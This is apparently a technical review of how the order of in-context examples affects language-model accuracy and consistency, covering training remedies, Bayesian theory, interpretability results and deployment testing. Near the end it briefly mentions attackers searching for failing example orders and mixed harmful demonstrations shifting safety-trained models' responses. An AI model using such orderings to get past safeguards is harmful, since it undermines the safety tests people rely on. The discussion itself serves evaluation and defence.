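The amount of training is a more likely cause. Both methods made three passes over their data with eight prompts per update. SFT had 2,000 prompts and made 750 updates, while PAFT had 16,000 and made 6,000. PAFT therefore trained on each worked answer 24 times instead of three, which makes the model more likely to overfit, meaning that it memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, PAFT lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 15.6 points and its consistency by 6.4 points. Because both fell, this looks more like general damage than a trade of accuracy for consistency.

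Running SFT for 24 passes without shuffling would separate the two causes, but the paper has no such run. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) included this kind of control in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, but for answer options rather than demonstrations. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose from a list of options and tested it with the options in several orders. The table shows averages over three datasets not used in training. The gap is average accuracy minus the worst-case score over the orders tried.

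| Training | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 59.5% | 12.4 |
| Two passes, new option orders each time | 58.7% | 11.8 |
| Four passes, new option orders each time | 57.1% | 12.0 |
| Four passes, same option order each time | 56.9% | 16.8 |

Training for four passes lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points with or without shuffling, so the repetition caused the loss. For the same number of passes, shuffling narrowed the gap by almost five points. The parallel with PAFT is imperfect, because the extra passes mostly didn't lower accuracy on datasets in the training mix, whereas PAFT lost accuracy on the task it trained on. But PAFT repeated a small dataset 24 times, while Liu and colleagues repeated about 890,000 examples at most four times. PAFT's losses are therefore weak evidence against shuffling itself, and more shuffling with the same amount of training might still have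 brought PEARL's shuffling baseline closer to PEARL.

### How reinforcement learning compares answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a written answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, scores answers relative to one another. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and answer i with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

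$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Two safeguards limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from the original model.

Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and is right six times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

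Ordinary GRPO compares answers to a single prompt, with the demonstrations in one order. If the same demonstrations appear in another order elsewhere in the training data, GRPO treats that version as an unrelated prompt.

### DGAO and its missing stability term

*Towards Order Fairness* proposes dual group advantage optimization (DGAO), which forms its groups from different orders. The model answers each query once under each of eight random orderings of the demonstrations, and these eight answers make up the group. Let $r_{ji}$ be the reward for query j under ordering i, $R_j$ the mean reward of the group, and b the mean reward of the whole batch of queries. The advantage, before rescaling, is

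$$A_{ji} = \alpha\,(R_j - b) + (1 - \alpha)\,(r_{ji} - R_j)$$

The paper describes the first bracket as rewarding groups that are stable across orders and the second as rewarding individual correct answers. The weight α balances the two and is 0.5 in the main experiments.

The first bracket measures how accurate the model is on one query compared with the rest of the batch, rather than how stable its answers are. A query that gets the same wrong answer in all eight orders is perfectly stable but has the lowest possible group mean. The paper notes that this is deliberate, since rewarding such a group would encourage consistent mistakes.

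A bigger problem appears when the terms are collected:

$$A_{ji} = (1 - \alpha)\,r_{ji} + (2\alpha - 1)\,R_j - \alpha b$$

At α = 0.5 the group mean has a coefficient of zero, which leaves

$$A_{ji} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{ji} - b)$$

DGAO then divides by the standard deviation over the batch, which removes the factor of one half as well. Every right answer in the batch gets the same advantage, whether the model was right in all eight orders or only in that one. In its main experiments, DGAO is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers, with reordered prompts and an average taken over the batch. It has no separate term for stability, but it can still make a model more stable, because a model that is right in every order is also consistent.

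Above 0.5, the group mean affects the advantage and can reverse its sign. For a batch with a mean reward of 0.5, the next table compares a query that the model gets right in seven of eight orders with one it gets right in only one. The last two columns give measured results for Llama-3.2-3B on SearchQA, where the model answers a question using five retrieved documents.

| α | Right answer, 7 of 8 right | Wrong answer, 7 of 8 right | Right answer, 1 of 8 right | Wrong answer, 1 of 8 right | SearchQA accuracy | SearchQA consistency rate |
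|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 61.98% | 80.30% |
| 0.5 | +0.250 | −0.250 | +0.250 | −0.250 | 62.51% | 84.72% |
| 0.8 | +0.325 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.325 | 59.80% | 87.50% |
| 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 57.82% | 80.39% |

At α = 0.8, training encourages the one wrong answer to the easy query and discourages the one right answer to the hard query. In this example the signs reverse at α = 0.7, though the exact point depends on the two means. Measured accuracy starts to fall clearly at about the same value, from 62.45% at 0.6 to 61.20% at 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.8, accuracy falls by 2.7 points while consistency rises by 2.8, the same pattern that PAFT produced. The paper concludes that values from 0.4 to 0.6 work best because they balance the two goals. Judging by the algebra, a simpler reason may be that the group mean has little or no influence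 in that range.

### Results on reordered demonstrations

Three of the datasets use few-shot prompts, with 16 demonstrations per prompt for SST-2 and four for GSM8K and CM17K, another set of mathematics problems. The training and test prompts for SQuAD v2 and SearchQA contain five documents in varying order, and only one of the documents is relevant. The table gives the change from SFT in percentage points, averaged over Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

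| Dataset | PAFT, accuracy | PAFT, consistency | DGAO, accuracy | DGAO, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | −6.8 | +1.9 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| CM17K | −5.5 | +7.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| SQuAD v2 | −9.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| SearchQA | −0.8 | +5.4 | +3.5 | +2.8 |

DGAO avoids PAFT's loss of accuracy, but it gains very little over SFT on demonstrations. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and few-shot dataset, by between 0.05 and 1.17 points. Seven of the nine changes in consistency were smaller than one point. If the test sets have 2,000 queries, like the training sets, an accuracy near 23% has a standard error of up to 0.9 points, so most of these accuracy gains could individually be chance. The rise in all nine combinations suggests that the effect is real but tiny. On SST-2, the models were already 97% to 99% consistent after SFT, which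 left little room for improvement.

DGAO and SFT also don't get equal amounts of training in this comparison. DGAO starts with supervised fine-tuning on half of the 16,000 reordered prompts, then makes three passes of reinforcement learning over the other half. On SearchQA, training Qwen-2.5-3B took 0.85 GPU-hours with DGAO and 0.22 with SFT.

DGAO's largest apparent success on demonstrations is a fall of about four points in the overconfidence rate on CM17K, but the reported figures can't all be right. A query's most common answer is either the correct one or the most common wrong one, so the consistency rate can't exceed accuracy plus the overconfidence rate. For all three DGAO models on CM17K, the reported consistency rate does exceed that sum. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy of 15.19% and overconfidence of 51.14% add up to 66.33%, but the reported consistency rate is 70.61%. If the accuracy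 and consistency figures are correct, this model's overconfidence rate fell by at most 1.4 points, not the reported 5.7.

The paper also compares DGAO with GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | GSM8K, accuracy | GSM8K, consistency | SQuAD v2, accuracy | SQuAD v2, consistency |
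|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.85% | 56.78% | 73.73% | 88.98% |
| PPO | 22.99% | 56.21% | 73.02% | 86.90% |
| GRPO | 22.92% | 55.70% | 73.11% | 88.15% |
| DGAO, α = 0 | 23.09% | 56.27% | 75.41% | 89.16% |
| DGAO, α = 0.5 | 23.19% | 58.47% | 75.44% | 89.60% |

With α = 0, DGAO compares answers only within a group, much as GRPO does, and still achieves nearly all of its accuracy gain on SQuAD v2. This gain must come from something other than comparisons beyond the group, perhaps the initial supervised training on reordered prompts or the mixing of orders within a group.

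Raising α from 0 to 0.5 mainly affected consistency, which rose on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 4.4 points. A plausible reason is that at α = 0, a query the model gets right in all eight orders provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero. At α = 0.5, the answers to that query still have a positive advantage, so training makes them more probable.

Other remedies did no better on few-shot examples. Asking Llama-3.2-3B to ignore the order of the text changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 points on each few-shot dataset. Lu and colleagues' method of searching for a good ordering had an equally small effect.

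These results do not measure resistance to an attacker. Each test query appeared in eight random orders, and the paper reports neither a worst-case score nor a search for damaging orders. With 16 demonstrations, eight orders give little idea of the worst case. The mathematics tasks had only 24 possible orders, so testing them all would have taken only three times as much computation.

### Documents, longer prompts and larger models

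DGAO helps more with retrieved documents. On SearchQA, it raised all three models' accuracy by 3.4 to 3.8 points and their consistency by 2.3 to 3.5 points. It may have made the models better at finding the one relevant document among five, a skill with no close equivalent when all the demonstrations in a prompt are relevant.

The gains on documents also carried over to longer prompts. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with five SQuAD v2 documents per prompt, was 3.3 points more accurate than the SFT model with 32 documents and 3.5 points more accurate with 64. Its consistency was 1.3 and 0.8 points higher, respectively. PAFT's accuracy with 64 documents was only 25%, compared with 49% for SFT.

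DGAO raised accuracy on SST-2 by 0.8 points with 32 demonstrations and by 0.4 points with 64, but the test is of doubtful value because the model was often failing to do the task at all. Accuracy after SFT fell from 89% with 16 demonstrations to 57% with 32. The overconfidence rate was only 24%, although a task with two labels has only one wrong label to settle on, so at least 19% of the answers must have been something other than "positive" or "negative".

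The paper tests whether stability transfers between tasks by training models on one dataset, testing them on another, and comparing their ratios of consistency to accuracy. A higher ratio is supposed to mean better stability at a given accuracy, but lower accuracy also raises the ratio. On GSM8K, the ratio is 2.5 for both SFT and DGAO and 4.0 for PAFT, so the least accurate model scores best. The ratio is therefore not good evidence that DGAO's stability transfers to new tasks.

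Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern as the smaller models. DGAO raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points on the few-shot datasets and by 3.3 to 3.7 points on SearchQA. The changes are very close to those of the smaller models from the same families. For instance, PAFT raised Qwen's SearchQA accuracy by 1.13 points at both sizes, which is surprising for separate training runs.

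### Rewarding agreement between orders of answer options

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning against order sensitivity before DGAO, which *Towards Order Fairness* presents as the first method to do so. They trained models that judge which of two responses is better, which often change their verdict when the responses swap places. The model writes 16 judgments in each order. Each judgment's advantage is the sum of two terms, one relative to all 32 judgments and one relative to the 16 in the same order.

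They tested a 7-billion-parameter judge on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs. A pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so accuracy here is a worst-case score.

| Training | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.14% | 68.86% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.00% | 73.43% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.71% | 77.71% |
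| Comparison across orders only | 49.14% | 69.43% |
| Comparison across and within orders | 56.86% | 81.14% |

Comparing answers only across orders barely helped. Xu and colleagues explain this with an example in which the model does well in one order and badly in the other. An occasional good judgment in the harder order is only slightly better than the overall average, so it gets an advantage of 0.29, whereas a comparison within that order would give it 1.73. DGAO also lacks a within-order comparison because it takes only one answer per order. Adding such a comparison might improve it.

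Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, add an explicit reward for agreement, which DGAO lacks. Their method, PA-GRPO, presents each four-option question in five orders: the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA and so on) and the reverse. The model writes eight answers in each. For a choice between two responses, PA-GRPO uses both orders. It has two additions to GRPO:

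- The *cross-permutation advantage* compares each answer with the mean for all orders of the question, instead of the mean for its own order.
- The *consistency reward* for a four-option question is +1 if an answer picks the option chosen most often across all orders, and −1 if it doesn't or if there is a tie. For two responses, it is +1 when paired answers from the two orders agree and −1 when they differ.

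PA-GRPO's total reward is +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the consistency reward multiplied by a weight λ, plus small terms for length and format. Without the small terms, the total rewards on a four-option question are as follows.

| Answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the most common choice | +1.5 | +2 | +3 |
| Right, but not the most common choice | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
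| Wrong, but the most common choice | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong, and not the most common choice | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

When the model mostly picks the same wrong option, the right option earns no more reward than the wrong one at the default λ = 1, and less at λ = 2. The experiments show a mild version of this effect. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks, while consistency rose on three and fell on four. An explicit reward for agreement can therefore bring back the problem that DGAO was designed to avoid, so it has to stay small relative to the reward for correct answers.

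Four of the benchmarks involve judging two responses, and the other three are multiple-choice. Zheng and colleagues tested every possible order. The table shows accuracy and then consistency, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | No further training | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9 / 43.6 | 66.1 / 74.9 | 68.7 / 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 / 66.9 | 70.0 / 79.0 | 74.7 / 84.8 |
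| Qwen3-32B | 73.7 / 79.7 | 79.1 / 87.2 | 79.8 / 88.0 |

GRPO had the same training budget as PA-GRPO and also trained on reordered prompts, so this comparison is fairer than those for DGAO. GRPO accounts for most of the gain in consistency on all three models. PA-GRPO adds 3.4 and 5.8 points on the two smaller models and less than one point on the largest. On Llama, the cross-permutation advantage alone raised average consistency by about 1.3 points over GRPO, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment a shared comparison alone did worse than GRPO. Whether comparing answers across orders helps seems to depend on the task and the training data. Zheng and colleagues trained only on examples that Llama had answered inconsistently, which probably helped GRPO too.

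PA-GRPO's results show that reinforcement learning can improve accuracy and consistency together when the answer is a choice from a short list. PA-GRPO never reorders demonstrations, so its results don't show that the method works for them. Adapting it to tasks with fixed labels would be easy because the answers are simple to compare. Longer answers would be harder because computing the consistency reward requires a way to check whether two texts mean the same thing.

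One of Zheng and colleagues' tests suggests that consistency learned on one kind of reordering may not fully carry over to another. In training, the options move while the letters stay in place, so the correct letter changes. In this test, each option kept its letter when it moved, so the correct output stayed the same, which is closer to reordering demonstrations. On PreferenceBench, one of the judging benchmarks, the PA-GRPO version of Llama was consistent on 87.2% of pairs with the kind of reordering it had trained on, but on only 66.9% with the new kind. The difference was smaller on most other benchmarks, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, consistency was higher with the new kind.

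## How far behaviour set by examples can be relied on

The examples an operator puts in a prompt are evidence about a task, and Bayesian inference is the standard theory of learning from evidence. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, an ideal Bayesian learner gives the same answer in every order. A model whose answer changes with the order therefore departs from the ideal prediction in at least some orders.

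### What an ideal learner would predict

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability p(t) for each task t that the examples might illustrate. After demonstrations $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it updates these probabilities in proportion to how well each task explains the demonstrations:

$$p(t \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto p(t) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid t)$$

It then predicts the output y for a query x by averaging over the tasks:

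$$p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

The demonstrations affect the prediction only through a product, which is the same in any order. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives this invariance formally. Falck and colleagues add the converse, which is de Finetti's theorem. Under mild conditions, any predictor that treats its data as exchangeable is equivalent to a Bayesian learner of this kind.

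Suppose a learner sees three positive labels and one negative, and initially considers every rate of positive labels equally likely. The probability that the next label is positive is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, regardless of where the negative label appears in the order.

### Martingale tests

Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of exchangeability without reordering anything. Given n observations, a model predicts the next one. It could instead generate several further observations and then predict a later one. Averaged over everything the model might generate in between, the two predictions should agree:

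$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

Under the *martingale property*, a model's average prediction stays the same when observations it generated are added to its context. These observations contain no new evidence, so if the average prediction drifts, the model is using its own output as evidence about the world.

In the simplest experiment, the models saw 50 flips of a biased coin and generated either 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a text version, in which each line described an invented patient's symptom and disease.

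Failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than failures over short ones, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The failures over shorter continuations are enough to show that these models were not exact Bayesian learners on exchangeable data. They don't show how far the models' predictions were from the ideal ones, or how much the difference matters.

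### What the deviations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result and measure the cost. They use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Let b be the ideal prediction, $q_\pi$ the model's prediction under ordering π, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over orderings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(b \,\|\, q)$ is the extra log loss from predicting q instead of b. The average extra loss then has two parts:

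$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D(b \,\|\, q_\pi)\big] = D(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

J measures how much worse the prediction is when using one ordering instead of averaging over all of them. It is zero when every ordering gives the same prediction.

The measured losses are small. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, while a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Chlon and colleagues also gave the smaller model 1,200 MMLU questions, each with eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. Averaging its probabilities over the orders raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%. Of the 359 questions it still got wrong, it had been wrong in every order on 319 and right in at least one order on the other 40. If about 40 of its correct answers were also wrong in at least one order, its worst-case score over these orders would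 be about 67%. That would be a much smaller drop than in PEARL's experiments, perhaps because exam questions mostly test what a model already knows.

However, a model with a low log loss can still change its answer when the examples are reordered. Suppose the ideal probability of "positive" is 60%, and a model gives 72% in one order and 48% in another. The average is exactly 60% and the extra loss is only 0.045 bits, but the model's most probable answer has switched from "positive" to "negative". Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictions can differ between orders for a given extra loss. For an extra loss of 0.020 bits, the limit allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points between two random orders.

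Their reply therefore matters most to people who use the probabilities themselves, such as forecasters. An operator who acts on the model's top answer needs to know how often that answer changes.

### When order carries information

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that exchangeability is an assumption about how the data arise, not about the network that reads them. The assumption fails in much ordinary text, where later statements correct or update earlier ones. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* notes that an ideal learner may depend on order when someone chooses each input based on earlier results, or when the source of the examples changes over time.

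Given three positive labels and one negative, a learner that expects change might give each label half the weight of the one after it. With the same starting assumption as before, it gives "positive" a probability of 71% if the negative label came first and 48% if it came last. This weighting is sensible if the source of the labels is changing, but wrong if it is fixed. It is often unclear from the prompt which applies, so a compromise between the two may be reasonable for a model trained on ordinary text.

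Chlon and colleagues have some direct evidence that the same mechanism can help or harm. They restarted the position numbers at each demonstration in Qwen2.5-7B, without retraining it. On coin flips, where the position signal was mostly noise, this reduced the variance between orders about 21-fold and raised the log loss only from 0.616 to 0.636. On a control task where the signal was essential because the first demonstration had a special meaning, the log loss rose from 0.124 to 0.660.

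Models can also learn to tell such tasks apart. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's responses in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials in 50 random orders. The predictions barely varied in an experiment with independent trials, where people picked the odd one out of three objects. They changed with the order, as they should, when people chose between rewards at different times and each offer depended on the previous answer. This required training on similar data, so a general-purpose model may not make the distinction as well.

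Useful habits learned from text can't fully explain the sensitivity to order, though. Models trained on similar text should share such habits and so tend to do badly with the same orders, but Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rankings of orders for two sizes of GPT-3. At least in those early models, much of the sensitivity seems to have been specific to each network.

### Recognizing the task and using the examples

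When the order of the examples changes, a model could fail to identify the task, or it could identify the task and still use the examples badly. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, tried to separate these two failures with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output.

The ordering test used Llama-2-7B and prompts that paired names with sports. Kim replaced a late layer's output at the query with the same layer's output from another prompt. The model should still name a sport if the other prompt had the same task, but lose that tendency if it had a different task, such as pairing names with foods. The difference between the two effects measures how strongly the copied output represents the type of task. Over all 24 orders of four demonstrations, this difference averaged 96.7%, with a standard deviation of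 1.9 points and a range from 89.7% to 98.4%.

The model's internal signal for "name a sport" was nearly constant across orderings, which shows that a model can still recognise the task when its examples are reordered. It doesn't show that the answer stays the same, because the measure adds up the probabilities of many words in a category and would stay high even if a new order changed the answer from tennis to basketball. The result also comes from one older model and one easy task.

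Other results from Kim suggest that links between particular inputs and outputs are less reliable. Patching transferred the type of task in every trial, but it transferred a specific name–sport pair in only 62%. A smaller model, OPT-1.3B, failed on 11 of 24 test items, and in eight of these it gave the output of a different demonstration. Kim attributes those eight errors to recency, but the definition used for them counts a match with any wrong demonstration, not just the last one. The errors are therefore good evidence that the model copied from the wrong example, but poor evidence that recency was the cause.

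This fits the early finding that bad orders mostly made GPT models overuse one valid label. But a model can also fail to recognise the task, as happened with the longer sentiment prompts in *Towards Order Fairness*.

Kim also reports that recency effects were 43% stronger on tasks the model had little prior knowledge of, such as arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers. The statistical support for this is unclear. The reported correlation of −0.49 has a p-value of 0.033, but the p-value would be about 0.2 with only the eight tasks listed, so the calculation must have used more data points. If the effect is real, order matters most when operators most need examples, such as when they teach a model a company's private categories.

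Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They edited the reviews in 32-shot sentiment prompts, often by adding a negation, and updated the labels so that every example remained correct. When they edited all 32, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, while the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Large models can already judge sentiment without much help from the examples, so their stability on this task is weak evidence that they would be stable on one they had to learn from the prompt.

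The harmful positions also differed between models. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 70.1% when the edited examples came first and 58.1% when they came last. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 85.2% when they came first and 92.8% when they came last. These prompts differ in content as well as order, but the results are another reason not to apply advice about placement for one model to another.

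### Order tests on current models

No one appears to have published a test of reordered demonstrations on the strongest commercial models of 2026. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, a November 2026 benchmark of few-shot prompting on judging whether one sentence follows from another, treats order as outside its scope.

The nearest evidence comes from smaller models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across example orders, slightly more than the 2.0 points from changing the examples themselves. Two small reasoning models from DeepSeek, which work through a problem before answering, had the largest standard deviations in the study, at 3.6 and 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 and 1.2 for Qwen2.5 models of about the same size. Chung and colleagues found that the spread grew with more worked solutions in both Qwen3-14B, a reasoning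 model, and Qwen2.5-14B, which is not one. Reasoning before the answer evidently doesn't remove order sensitivity, at least at these sizes.

A related test covers larger and newer models. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models up to 2,000 items in one prompt and asked which of two labels was more common. The items included film reviews to classify as positive or negative and math problems with odd or even answers. In the main experiment, 1,100 items had one label and 900 the other. A model that labelled each item independently with 90% accuracy and then counted correctly would choose the wrong label as more common about once in a billion attempts.

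Each set appeared in seven patterns. One was random, four grouped items with the same label into blocks, and two mostly alternated the labels. The table shows six of the models. Accuracy and the gap are calculated only from runs that produced a usable answer.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst pattern | Runs without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40 points | 1% |
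| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8% | 64 points | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2% | 50 points | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 47 points | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90 points | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70 points | 0% |

Chance inflates these gaps somewhat. Most patterns had only 30 runs per model, so the best and worst of seven patterns would differ by roughly 20 points even if order had no effect. But all 15 models had gaps of at least 40 points, and order affected them in similar ways. Models generally did best when the majority label came first, and over half of those compared did worst when it was in the middle.

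The first block may have so much influence because the models skip later items. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados read 222 reasoning traces from four models, all of which led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. In one case, it checked about ten of 2,000 items and guessed. However, written reasoning may not fully reflect what a model computes.

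Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Three models still showed gaps of 43 to 74 points when tested with a reminder to process every item, a suggestion to count in batches, and instructions that the model wrote for itself. Raising the output limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens helped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B finish, cutting unusable answers from 34% to 1%, but its gap only fell from 62 points to 50.

These items are unlabelled, and the model has to count them instead of learning a task from them, so they are not demonstrations. Length is also unlikely to make a model skip part of a four-shot prompt. Still, the result shows that recent models, including reasoning models, can give order-dependent answers to a question whose correct answer plainly doesn't depend on order. The result may be more relevant to prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, though order effects were still visible with 100 items.

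### Testing and deployment

A successful test with the examples in one order is evidence about that order only. That can be enough for an operator who always sends the same examples in the same order and tests that exact prompt on many queries. The operator needs to repeat the test after changing the model or any of the examples, because an order that works well with one model or set of examples doesn't reliably work well with another.

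When the order of examples can vary, as it can when a retrieval program picks them, testing random orders limits how common failures can be but doesn't rule them out. If a prompt with ten demonstrations passes in 20 random orders, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all orders fail. But ten demonstrations have 3.6 million possible orders, so about 500,000 could still fail. After 300 successful tests, up to 36,000 could. These orders would rarely come up by accident, but an attacker needs to find only one. With four demonstrations, testing all 24 orders would find every failing order for a given query.

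The same problem affects safety tests. Dai and Patel found that when a prompt mixes harmless and harmful demonstrations, their order affects how safety-trained models respond (*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, 2026).

PEARL narrows the gap between average and worst-case performance, but most of it remains. A provider that receives demonstrations as separate items has the simpler option of sorting them, for example alphabetically, before building the prompt. Every submitted order then produces the same prompt, so reordering has no effect. This needs no training and works with any model. The sorted order will be bad for some queries, but if alphabetical order is unrelated to difficulty, the model should score about its average instead of its worst case. For the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in PEARL's four-shot tests, that would nearly double the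 score.

Sorting the examples destroys any information in their original order. Like Set-LLM, it also requires the provider to know where each example begins and ends. A user who can edit the examples can still influence their positions in the sorted order.

Examples are not a good way to enforce a strict rule, even with sorting and testing. If every answer must be one of five permitted codes, a short program can check each output regardless of the order of the examples. The program can't check whether the model chose the right code, but a low consistency rate can still warn of errors.
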